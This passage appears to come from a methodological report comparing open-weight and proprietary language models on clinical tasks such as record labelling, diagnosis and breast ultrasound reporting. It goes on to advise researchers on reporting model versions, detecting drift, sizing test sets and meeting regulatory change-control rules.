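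A locally hosted model still needs other security measures. The Brussels assistant can retrieve only records that the user has permission to open, and the hospital logs access to patient data. Patient information stays on the hospital's network, but the assistant also searches administrative documents stored in a private Microsoft cloud account, so the hospital still depends on an outside company for those.

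Privacy rules can make results harder to reproduce. According to Griot and colleagues, the Brussels application stores no patient data beyond the user's session, which reduces the risk of a leak. But a researcher who wants to rerun an analysis needs a lasting copy of every prompt and answer. A research project would need permission to keep that copy and a secure place to store it, even if the model ran entirely within the hospital.

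## How accurate open models are compared with proprietary ones on medical tasks

As of December 2026, the strongest language models are closed, and the best open-weight ones are some months behind. That gap is in general ability, so a research group can't use it to work out how many more mistakes an open model would make on its own patients' records. Open models score about the same as closed ones on some medical tasks and clearly worse on others. Some of the best open models are also too large for most hospitals to run.

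Medical studies take so long to publish that they rarely cover the latest models. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most current comparisons, covering 44 models released between December 2024 and April 2026. The closed models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the open ones included Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Companies have since released newer models of both kinds.

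### Extracting facts from clinical text

By 2024, open models could extract findings from radiology reports well. *Privacy-ensuring Open-weights Large Language Models Are Competitive with Closed-weights GPT-4o* (Nowak, Wulff and colleagues, Radiology, 2025) compared 17 open-weight models with four OpenAI models and older rule-based software, using 3,927 public chest X-ray reports in English and 18,500 private ones in German. The private reports are a useful check because the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. According to UKB (2025), the university hospital in Bonn where the work took place, the team published its code and methods under an open licence so that other clinics could use them.

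Clinical notes are longer and less orderly than X-ray reports. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, had 46 models read 380 notes from two American hospitals and decide whether each patient had any of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or liver disease. They concluded that the larger open models performed as well as the commercial ones or better. They based this on the F1-score, in which precision is the share of reported conditions that are real:

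F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The last column of the table shows how many conditions a model reports for every 100 real ones, calculated by dividing sensitivity by precision.

| Model | Type | Sensitivity | Precision | F1-score | Reported per 100 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Closed | 66.7% | 78.8% | 72.2% | 85 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 64.4% | 78.5% | 70.7% | 82 |
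| GPT-4 | Closed | 60.9% | 83.1% | 70.3% | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% | 108 |
| Qwen 2 72B | Open | 68.5% | 76.7% | 72.4% | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 75.8% | 67.6% | 71.5% | 112 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open | 60.9% | 73.0% | 66.4% | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 75.9% | 54.4% | 63.4% | 140 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open | 71.0% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 167 |

The best open and closed models differ by only about two points in F1-score, but they make different mistakes. GPT-4 would undercount these conditions by about 27%, while Llama 3.3 70B would overcount them by about 8%. A research group that switched from GPT-4 to Llama halfway through a study would see a large apparent rise in illness.

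The paper appeared in November 2026, but the only closed models it tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired from its own API a year earlier. The open models were about as old, so the comparison is reasonably even, but it can't show how 2026 models compare.

The reference labels may also have limited the scores. A medical student and a first-year radiology resident wrote them under a senior radiologist's supervision, and nobody labelled any notes twice to check how often two people agreed. The best model in each of the four families scored between 70% and 73%. Errors or judgement calls in the labels could have kept all four from scoring higher and hidden a difference between them.

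Other studies of classification also found small gaps. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested how well 17 systems could use German lists of diagnoses to calculate the Charlson index, a score that summarises a patient's other illnesses. Both commercial and open models agreed substantially with the experts' scores, with an accuracy of up to 78.5%. *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance* (Yesil, 2026) reports a study which found that locally hosted models could match cloud-hosted ones at picking out urgent messages from patients. The local models included versions of Llama 4, and the cloud-hosted models included GPT-5.

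Proprietary models had a clear advantage over open ones on Thai records. In *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find every medication, procedure, laboratory test and clinical finding in 200 documents, many of which mixed Thai with English terms and local abbreviations. Human annotators had marked 5,700 of these items. A strict scoring rule required a model to mark exactly the same words as the annotators, while a loose rule also accepted near matches.

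| Model | Type | Strict F1-score | Loose F1-score | Sensitivity, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 73.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 66.7% | 81.5% | 77.6% |
| MedGemma | Open | 56.9% | 68.8% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 3 | Open | 47.8% | 75.1% | 70.3% |

Qwen 3 trailed Gemini by more than 25 points under the strict rule but by only 8 under the loose one, so much of its deficit came from marking slightly different words than the annotators did. For example, marking "Amlodipine 5mg" when the annotators had marked only "Amlodipine" breaks the strict rule, but this would hardly matter to a study that needs to know whether a patient takes amlodipine. MedGemma's problem was more serious because it missed 43% of the items even under the loose rule.

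The models also had to match each item to its code in SNOMED CT, an international dictionary of clinical terms. Gemini, the closed model, had a strict F1-score of 44.7% on this task, compared with 34.0% for MedGemma and 26.8% for Qwen 3. All three scores were too low for a hospital to use the models without people checking the codes.

### Seven tasks with breast ultrasound reports

Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, from checking reports to advising on care. They collected 1,173 Chinese reports from three hospitals and gave 24 open and 20 closed models the same instructions for seven tasks. Two of the tasks were to assign a BI-RADS category, which indicates how suspicious a breast finding is. For two others, experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. Six ultrasound doctors did the same seven tasks on a smaller set of 30 cases each.

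| Task | Average open model | Average closed model | Best open model | Best closed model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find basic errors in a report | 40.6% | 42.7% | 57.1% | 55.9% | 66.7% |
| Find non-standard terms | 37.8% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Find conclusions that don't fit the findings | 58.6% | 61.0% | 68.2% | 79.1% | 88.2% |
| Assign BI-RADS from one type of scan | 41.2% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 58.8% | 85.6% |
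| Assign BI-RADS from several types | 61.5% | 71.8% | 81.2% | 81.9% | 90.0% |
| Assess response to treatment | 3.16 | 3.17 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.08 |
| Recommend follow-up | 4.31 | 4.30 | 4.83 | 4.85 | 1.68 |

The average closed model did significantly better at finding non-standard terms and at both BI-RADS tasks. The differences on the other four tasks were not significant, though a real gap is still possible. For basic errors, the 95% interval runs from 7 points worse for the open models to 3 points better.

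A hospital chooses one model, so the best model it can run matters more to it than the averages. Most of the gap disappears when the best open models are compared with the best closed ones. The exception is detecting conclusions that don't match the findings, where the best closed model led by 11 points. Over all seven tasks, the best open model, Kimi-K2.6, scored 65.6% and the best closed model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, scored 64.4%, a difference far too small to establish which is better. Selecting the best models after seeing the results also makes both sides look somewhat better than they would on new reports.

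The averages depend heavily on which models the researchers included. One closed model was right only 7.9% of the time on mismatched conclusions. Without it, the closed models would average about 64% on that task and their lead over open models would double. Six of the 24 open models don't reason before answering, and these did much worse on most tasks. Without them, the closed models' lead shrinks from 7.9 to 2.5 points for non-standard terms and from 10.3 to 6.8 points for BI-RADS with several types of scan.

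Differences between hospitals were larger than the gap between open and closed models. On the task with several types of scan, the open models averaged 76%, 73% and 36% at the three hospitals, and the closed ones 84%, 87% and 44%. Both kinds did poorly at the third hospital, which a published average could hide. Chinese companies made all five of the top open models, which may have helped with Chinese reports, and that advantage might not carry over to other languages.

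Doctors did far better than the average model of either kind on both BI-RADS tasks. The paper gives identical model scores for the full set of reports covering several types of scan and for the 30 cases that the doctors read, so one set of scores may have been copied by mistake. The experts' low ratings of the doctors' treatment and follow-up advice are also hard to interpret, because the experts may have preferred the models' fuller written explanations. That preference would be weak evidence that patients would get better care from the models' advice.

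### Diagnosing difficult cases

The best-known claim that an open model caught up with a proprietary one on diagnosis comes from Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*. They gave 70 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine to Llama 3.1 405B and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. Llama's list included the correct diagnosis in 49 cases (70%), compared with 45 (64%) for GPT-4. Llama put the correct diagnosis first in 41% of cases, and GPT-4 in 37%.

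The researchers ran only Llama, in August 2024, and took GPT-4's results from an evaluation published in 2023. OpenAI had already released GPT-4o when they ran Llama, so the study compared a new open model with an older proprietary one. Reviewers also graded the two models' answers in separate rounds, so part of the difference between the models could come from changes in how strictly they graded. The reviewers initially agreed on 66% of GPT-4's scores and 78% of Llama's.

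The difference was not significant (p = 0.35). Under the usual form of McNemar's test, that p-value is consistent with about 11 cases that only Llama solved and 7 that only GPT-4 solved. With those counts, the true difference could range from a 6-point advantage for GPT-4 to an advantage of about 17 points for Llama. The study had too few cases to show that the models were equally good.

Buckley and colleagues tested Llama on 22 cases published after its training to check whether it had memorised earlier ones. It included the correct diagnosis in 16 of them (73%), which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for its accuracy. In the Harvard Medical School article *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases*, Gaige describes the study as comparing Llama and GPT-4 on 92 cases, but the paper gives GPT-4 results only for the original 70.

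Other studies found the closed model slightly ahead. *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2* (Sandmann, Riepenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used 110 cases from several specialities. GPT-4 did best overall, and Llama 2 did slightly worse. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* (2025) tested models on 1,933 radiology cases and gave credit if the correct diagnosis was among a model's first three suggestions. GPT-4o came first, closely followed by Llama-3-70B, both on these cases and on 60 brain scan cases that were not public.

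*Measuring the Accuracy and Reproducibility of DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2026) compared DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, with two closed models on multiple-choice clinical cases. GPT-4.1 made the fewest errors, followed by DeepSeek R1 and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek R1 gave consistent answers in 100% of the repeated tests, compared with 97.5% for GPT-4.1 and 92% for Claude. The dataset was small, so the order could change with other questions.

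Written cases may be too easy to reveal differences between current models. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported on 21 models that worked through clinical scenarios in stages. All reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at the earlier step of listing possible diagnoses. The New England Journal cases also give the model a full summary prepared by a doctor. Similar scores on such cases are therefore weak evidence that an open model would match a closed one in a clinic, where someone still has to decide which tests to order.

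### Models small enough for a hospital to run

In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, accuracy rose substantially with model size up to about 70 billion weights, then barely changed. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the F1-score rose from 63.4% with 8 billion weights to 71.2% with 70 billion and 71.5% with 405 billion. Nearly all the gain came from precision, because small models tended to report conditions that weren't there. Qwen 2.5 improved less consistently, scoring 66.4% with 7 billion weights, 69.1% with 32 billion and 67.9% with 72 billion.

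Very small models can be useless even when their sensitivity is excellent. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with human chart reviews of 10,659 patients at a hospital in Calgary, Canada. Llama 3.2 3B had an average sensitivity of 97%, but only 40% of the conditions it reported were real. A researcher who looked only at sensitivity might choose this model and count more than twice as many cases as there really were.

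A hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland, found that small models failed at most of its complex tasks. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French records, without training them further or showing them examples. In the simplest test, the team hid two sentences in a discharge letter, one naming a dinosaur and the other giving its colour, and asked the models for the colour. Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 99.8%.

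The models did much worse on real medical work. When they searched 400 discharge letters for immune-related side effects of cancer treatment, the best F1-score was 0.35. Doctors found invented content in 55% of the translations by one medical model, Meditron3-Phi4. Ratings of the models' clinical advice and summaries for patients were mostly between "dissatisfied" and "neutral".

The team didn't test any closed models, because the hospital's rules barred it from sending patient data to outside services, so these failures don't show that closed models would have done better. They also don't show that local models in general are inadequate. The team had trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that also runs locally, to find names, dates and other identifying details. It scored 0.94 on this task and the best of the six scored 0.34, so the hospital needed training data here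 more than a larger model.

The six models were also old by late 2026, and newer ones of similar size can do considerably more. In the breast ultrasound study, Qwen3.6-27B scored 58.1% across all seven tasks, compared with 61.5% for GPT-5.5. It also beat the 53.2% scored by Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a version of the much larger model that the Brussels hospital runs. At 16-bit precision, its 27 billion weights take up 54 GB, so it would fit on a single H100 card. However, Cheng and colleagues used it through Azure, and a hospital that compressed it further would have to test it again.

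The best open model in that study was Kimi-K2.6. Its predecessor, Kimi-K2.5, has around a trillion weights, according to Çelebi and Penczynski's study of text classification outside medicine. At that size, even 4-bit weights would need about 500 GB of memory. Open models this large can match closed ones, but a hospital with one or two graphics cards can't run them.

### How quickly the gap is closing

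In the breast ultrasound study, newer open models outscored older ones by much more than closed models outscored open ones. Open models released in August and September 2025 averaged 44.6% over all seven tasks, and those released in April 2026 averaged 58.7%. The closed models, old and new together, led the open ones by an average of about 4 points. This is consistent with open models being some months behind closed ones, although the groups contained just four and six models and scores varied widely within each.

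Çelebi and Penczynski compared current open and proprietary models in more controlled conditions, using messages from economics experiments. They gave every model the same detailed instructions and examples, of the kind human annotators might get. Recognising promises and one task on strategic thinking were easier than a second strategic-thinking task with six categories.

| Model | Type | Promises | Strategy, easier task | Strategy, harder task |
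|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Closed | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Open | 86.7% | 83.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT 5.4-nano | Closed | 72.0% | 78.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Open | 78.5% | 82.8% | 68.2% |

The large open model matched GPT 5.4 on the two easier tasks and scored about 4 points lower on the hardest. Qwen 3.5 9B, which can run on consumer hardware, beat OpenAI's small model on the promises task and came within about a point of GPT 5.4 on the easier strategy task. A hospital may therefore lose little accuracy by using a small model on an easy task, but quite a lot on a hard one.

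Better instructions made a far larger difference to accuracy than the choice between the two large models. GPT 5.4 got 47.4% right on the easier strategy task with a one-line definition of each category, and 84.0% with the full instructions and examples. A research group that can't use the strongest model may gain more accuracy by defining its outcomes more clearly, including examples of borderline patients, than it loses by using an open model.

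Medical text may be harder to classify than these messages, which came from games with fixed rules. Clinical notes contain more abbreviations and contradictions. The researchers also scored only the messages on which two human annotators had agreed, and a medical study can't leave out every patient whose record is ambiguous.

### What can distort a comparison

Publication dates are a poor guide to how current a comparison is. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, published in 2026, tested GPT-4o and three open models in July and August 2024. The models were from the same period, but the researchers used GPT-4o through its chat page and ran the open models on their own workstation, so any difference could come partly from hidden instructions or other features of the chat page.

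Further training can matter more than whether a model is open. Shi and colleagues' Qwen2-7B beat GPT-4 on trial interviews, but only after they fine-tuned it on similar calls. *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o* (2025) reports that a model built to summarise radiology reports had a median F1-score of 0.58, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o. Such results are useful to a hospital with enough examples to train its own model. They don't show that an open model would beat GPT-4o without further training, or that GPT-4o would still lose after similar training.

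Using the same prompt for every model can still favour one of them. In *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, researchers chose the prompts that worked best for a local Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and, for consistency and fairness, used them unchanged with GPT-4.1. But a prompt that suits a small model may not produce a large model's best results. A fairer test would adjust the prompt for each model on one set of notes, with the same number of attempts, and then compare the models on new notes.

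Compression usually puts the open model at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* compared compressed (quantised) open models on a workstation with an unquantised GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers. Tangchitnob and colleagues acknowledge that quantisation may have lowered the open models' scores on Thai records. Both studies fairly test what a hospital with that equipment would get, but they underestimate what the same models could do on better machines. Cheng and colleagues' comparison has the opposite problem, because they used every open model through an API and tested none on a hospital's own hardware.

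Some comparisons don't help a hospital choose a model because neither model is good enough for the task. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, neither model reliably found mistakes in radiology reports. The researchers also ran each model only once, as Cheng and colleagues did, so neither study can separate small differences between models from ordinary variation between runs.

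### When to accept lower accuracy for more control

A few percentage points of accuracy matter most when someone acts on each answer. If a model decides which patients a doctor calls back, an error can harm a patient, and correcting the overall rate afterwards doesn't help that patient. The same is true of removing names from records before sharing them. For such work, a hospital should use the most accurate method its privacy rules allow, which may be a small local model trained for the task, as in Lausanne.

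Small differences in specificity also matter when the outcome is rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients had the event, a model with 98% specificity would produce about 20 false positives, while one with 95% would produce 49.

Lower accuracy matters less when a study needs only an overall rate and people check a sample of the labels. Suppose the interview group can choose between a closed model with 95% sensitivity and specificity and a local one with 90% for both. Suppose also that the true event rate is 20%, people check 200 of the 1,000 interviews, and the group corrects the result with the tuned form of prediction-powered inference. The standard error would be 1.8 percentage points with the closed model and 2.1 with the local one. If people checked about 100 more interviews, the local model's estimate would be as precise as the closed model's.

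The local model can be the better choice if the group checks a sample only once and then uses the model for years. Suppose an update lowers the closed model's specificity from 95% to 90% and nobody notices. Correcting the rate with the old figures would then give 24.4% instead of the true 20%. The frozen local model makes more mistakes at the start, but correcting its rate would still give 20%, provided that the interviews haven't changed.

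The group has to measure that error on its own records, since the same model can do well at one hospital and badly at another. The kind of error can also change with the task. In the breast ultrasound study, both open and proprietary models tended to choose too high a BI-RADS category when they had one type of scan and too low a category when they had several types, so a correction based on the first task would have worsened results on the second.

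Çelebi and Penczynski argue that losing a closed model is less serious than critics suggest, because its successor will give similar and probably better answers. They measured agreement between successive GPT models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was about 0.9 for promises, compared with 0.48 between the two human annotators. However, this comparison favors the models because their figure excludes the messages that the annotators disagreed on, while the human figure includes them.

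An alpha of 0.9 would still be too low for some purposes. If 20% of interviews were labelled "hospitalised", about 32 of every 1,000 labels would change between models, and the interview group allows only 20. That could be acceptable for checking a broad finding, but for an exact rerun, or for comparing this year's patients with last year's, the group would do better with a slightly less accurate model that it can keep.

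Researchers can't substitute an open model when the proprietary model is the subject of the study. For example, a safety test of a chatbot that patients use must be run on that chatbot, because an open model with the same score could still give them different advice.

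## How researchers can report, check and archive work done with language models

Some researchers have to use a hosted model, either because they are studying it or because no open model they can run is accurate enough. They can't stop the provider from changing or retiring the model, but they can record exactly what they used, test whether the model changes, and keep its answers, so that others can check the result later.

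### What the checklists require

According to McKinney and colleagues, many journals now require authors to follow a reporting guideline. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) updates MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist for studies of how accurately models do medical tasks. The 2024 version mainly covered chat pages, and the update adds APIs and local models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of studies and has 19 main items and 50 subitems.

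A newer checklist, REFINE, appeared in February 2026. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) describes how 54 experts from 16 countries voted on its contents. The final checklist has 44 items. The table compares the reporting items in the three checklists.

| | MI-CLEAR-LLM | TRIPOD-LLM | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Name, developer and version, ideally the snapshot; for a local model, the source of the weights and their revision | Name, version and last date of training | Name, developer, version or API identifier, release date and training cutoff |
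| Date of use | Yes, for proprietary models | Yes, for closed models | Only if the model has no official release date |
| Access route | Chat page, API or local, with the reason for the choice | No separate item | Chat page or API, and where the model ran |
| Settings | Temperature and similar settings | Seed, temperature, maximum length and penalties | The same, plus top_k and top_p |
| Prompts | Full text of representative prompts, ready to copy | How authors designed and selected them | Full text, with a history of versions |
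| Repeated runs | Number of runs, how authors combined them and how well they agreed | Consistency of outputs, where relevant | Number of attempts, how authors chose the final answer and how much answers varied |

REFINE's rule on dates is too weak for hosted models, because a model can change after its release. Researchers should always give the dates on which they used a hosted model. None of the three checklists requires authors to retest a model later or to publish all its answers, although REFINE does cover logging interactions with the model.

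MI-CLEAR-LLM covers studies of a model's accuracy, so it may not apply to the interview study, which uses a model only to label patients. Readers of such a study still need the same details. McKinney and colleagues recommend reporting the prompts in these cases, and they also document their own use of AI for an illustration. The caption gives the model's name, the settings (default) and the date (6 October 2026).

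### What readers can do with each item

If a paper names the exact snapshot, another team can use the same model for as long as the provider serves it. Readers can also tell whether two papers used the same version. But once the provider retires the model, its name isn't enough to rerun the study. Since October 2026, a study that specifies gpt-4-0613 has been no easier to rerun on OpenAI's API than one that specifies only "GPT-4". For a local model, the revision number identifies the exact files, but someone still has to keep a copy of them.

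The date matters most when researchers used a chat page or an alias. Readers may be able to work out which snapshot was running by comparing the date with the provider's release notes and reports of faults, but they can't be certain, because providers don't say which snapshot a chat page uses. Readers can tell from the access route which hidden layers, such as a system prompt or a content filter, could have affected the answers, but not what those layers contained.

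Another team can reuse the settings in a rerun, as long as the model still accepts them. Repeated runs show how much disagreement to expect between outputs even with the same settings.

The full prompt remains useful after the model has gone, because other researchers can try it on a newer one. A description of the prompt is not enough. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which "Calculate the LI-RADS category" and "Determine the LI-RADS category" produced substantially different outputs. (LI-RADS is a system for classifying liver findings.)

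### How well studies comply

*Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 studies from leading medical journals against the original MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology studies against items from MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM.

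| Detail reported | Leading journals, to June 2024 | Radiology, to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% | 27.6% |
| Date of use | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Exact or full prompts | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Number of runs | 15.7% | 22.8% |

The two teams' figures for versions probably differ so much because they counted different things. Suh and colleagues looked for the exact version, while Ko and colleagues may have accepted a name such as "GPT-4". Authors in leading journals therefore nearly always said roughly which model they had used, but many probably didn't give enough detail for others to rerun the work.

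Hanauer, Chen and Zheng, in *Exploring Reproducibility Issues Related to the Use of Large Language Models*, found similar problems in 173 clinical papers from a PubMed search in February 2024. In 42% of the papers, the authors gave neither the version number nor the date of use. Of the 96 papers that used GPT-4, only 13 (14%) reported settings such as temperature. This was a conference poster without peer review, but its figure for settings is close to the 16.7% that Suh and colleagues give for radiology in their abstract. (Their main text gives 13.8%.)

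Reporting did not improve after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024. Suh and colleagues found that the share of radiology studies reporting full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, while the share reporting only partial prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%. This is weak evidence that the checklists don't work, because the later studies all came out within about five months, and many of the researchers had probably finished writing before they could have seen a checklist.

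Two small, more recent reviews also found gaps in reporting. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (July 2026) covered eight studies. None gave its prompts in full, and only two gave the model's settings. Silacci, Giachetti and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Agents for Physical Activity and Cognitive Training*, found prompts in seven of ten studies.

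### A protocol for hosted models

Before starting, the interview group should choose a dated snapshot and check when the provider plans to retire it. A model due to be retired in three months is a poor choice for a two-year study, even if it is the most accurate. The group should use an API, send each transcript in a separate request and record the model name returned with each answer.

It should then label all the transcripts within a few hours or days of each other, even if this means storing them until the last interview, unless staff need the results sooner to protect patients.

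Canpolat, Aksu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, put all their questions to three models on 17 February 2026. They used ten invented patients and started a new session for each. They asked each question only once, because doctors usually do the same. That is a fair reason to score single answers, but repeating the questions would have shown how much the advice a doctor gets depends on chance.

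The interview group should therefore run at least a sample of transcripts twice on the same day, and preferably all 1,000, since a second full run would cost only about €6–15 at the cloud prices given earlier. A sample might not show whether the group had met its limit of 2%. If 6 of 200 labels changed, the estimated answer change rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%.

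The group should save every raw output, meaning the model's complete reply before a script turns it into a label. If the script misread some replies, the group can then correct the labels without running the model again. It should also keep refusals, empty replies and error messages, because a sudden increase in these can reveal a change.

Researchers should save each reply with the transcript's number, the exact prompt, the settings, the time and any fingerprint or token probabilities the provider returned. They should store these records outside the provider's platform and calculate a checksum for each file, so they can later show that the files are unchanged. Replies can quote patients, so they may have to go into a restricted archive with the transcripts. Researchers can publish the labels, prompts and code if privacy rules allow.

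To check accuracy over time, the group also needs a fixed set of interviews that people have labelled. The labellers shouldn't see the model's answers before labelling, and nobody should use these interviews to write or improve the prompt. Park and colleagues warn that researchers who know the test data may choose prompts that happen to work well on it, even without copying any of it into the prompt.

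The group should run this test set just before and just after the main labelling. In a longer study, it should also repeat the test regularly, such as once a month and before each new batch. It can compare the new answers with the old ones even without human labels. If 3% of answers differ between two runs on the same day and 12% differ between runs a month apart, something has probably changed. The group can then use the human labels to check whether the model has become better or worse.

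If the model seems to have changed, the group should stop labelling and repeat the test the next day, in case the cause was a temporary fault. If the difference remains, the group should have people label a new random sample of the affected records by hand and use those labels to correct the results.

Before changing model versions, the group should run the old and new versions on the test set while both are available. It should decide in advance how large a fall in sensitivity or specificity it would accept. After the switch, it is often simplest to relabel all the earlier transcripts with the new version, so that the same version has labelled every patient's transcripts.

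### How large the test set has to be

McKinney and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size before a study that compares systems. For two runs on the same items, the group can use a formula based on McNemar's test:

n = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

Here n is the number of items, ψ is the share that switch between right and wrong, and δ is the net change in accuracy. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. Suppose 10% of items switch and accuracy falls by 4 percentage points:

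n = (1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √0.0984)² / 0.0016 ≈ 490

In a set of 490 interviews, about 49 would switch, roughly 34 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The 10% assumption is realistic, since about 11% of GPT-4's answers probably switched in the UK exam study. The table shows how the required number changes under other assumptions.

| Net change in accuracy | 5% of items switch | 10% switch | 20% switch |
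|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 240 | 490 | 980 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |

These numbers are large for a single study. At five minutes per interview, a person would need about 41 hours to label 490 interviews, almost half as many as the whole study contains. For a one-off analysis, the group would do better to have the model label every interview and people check a random sample of the results. A large test set makes more sense for a registry or hospital that will use the same system for years.

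A set of 490 can still miss an important change because, with a true event rate of 20%, it would contain only 98 hospital stays. If sensitivity fell by 4 points and 10% of those 98 labels switched, there would be only about a 24% chance of detecting the fall. GPT-4's sensitivity fell by about this much in the Chinese trial study. The group should therefore add extra hospital stays to the test set and analyse them separately.

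If 10% of the 490 items switched, with equal gains and losses, the test would find no significant change. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would run from about −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points, so the group could rule out a 4-point fall but not a 2-point one.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With twelve monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46%. At the 1% level it would be at most 11%, but the group would need a larger test set to keep the same power.

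### What regulators require when a model changes

Drug manufacturers and medical-device companies have to control changes more formally. The July 2025 draft of *Annex 22*, from PIC/S, an international organisation of medicines inspectorates, sets out rules for AI in the manufacture of medicines. Manufacturers would have to document any change to a tested model, the system around it or the process in which they use it, then decide whether to retest the model. They would have to fully justify any decision not to retest.

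They would also need to detect unauthorised changes, monitor the model's performance and check that new data still resemble the data it was designed for. A company would struggle to do this with a hosted model that could change without notice.

The draft goes further and excludes language models from critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, because a model in such a use must always give the same output for the same input. Some local models can do this in a deterministic mode, but the draft would still exclude them because it rules out language models by name. Manufacturers could use language models for less critical work if qualified staff made sure the outputs were suitable.

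These rules may change. A consultation on the draft Annex 22 suggested support for allowing generative AI, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page for a workshop scheduled for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The agency asked experts how manufacturers could keep safeguards effective when the underlying model changes, and how they could track changes made by cloud suppliers. PharmTech (2026) still described the annex as a draft on 13 August.

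In the United States, a medical-device company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes to a device in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device.

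The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that other changes may still require a new application. A company that builds a device on a hosted model could therefore plan a move from one snapshot to the next and specify the tests in advance, but it couldn't do this for an update it didn't know about. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents don't create legally enforceable responsibilities.

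Neither document would normally apply to a research group that labels old records, because the group isn't making a medicine or selling a device. Annex 22 also doesn't cover drug safety monitoring, the use that Dietrich and Hollstein tested, or medical devices, which the EU regulates under separate legislation.

Research can come under such rules when its purpose changes. If the interview group turned its classifier into a product that guided patients' treatment, the group could need permission to sell it as a medical device. If a drug company used the labels as the main outcome of a trial, it would probably have to show regulators how it had validated them. Even when no regulator is involved, researchers can record each change, the test they ran and why they accepted the result.

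### Combining open and closed models

Researchers can use both open and closed models in one study. The interview group could use a frozen open model for its main analysis and a closed model as a sensitivity check, to see whether the finding depends on the choice of model. Another team could then rerun the main analysis even after the provider retires the closed model. The group should decide which analysis is the main one before it sees either result, because otherwise it could pick the result it prefers.

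Comparing the two models' labels can also help to find errors. Suppose the open model mislabels 100 of the 1,000 interviews and the closed one mislabels 50. If their errors were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 140 interviews, and people who read those would find all but about 5 of the open model's errors. But both models are likely to mislabel some of the same ambiguous interviews. If they shared 30 errors, they would disagree on only 90 interviews, and the readers would miss all 30. So the group also needs to check a random sample of the interviews on which the models agree.

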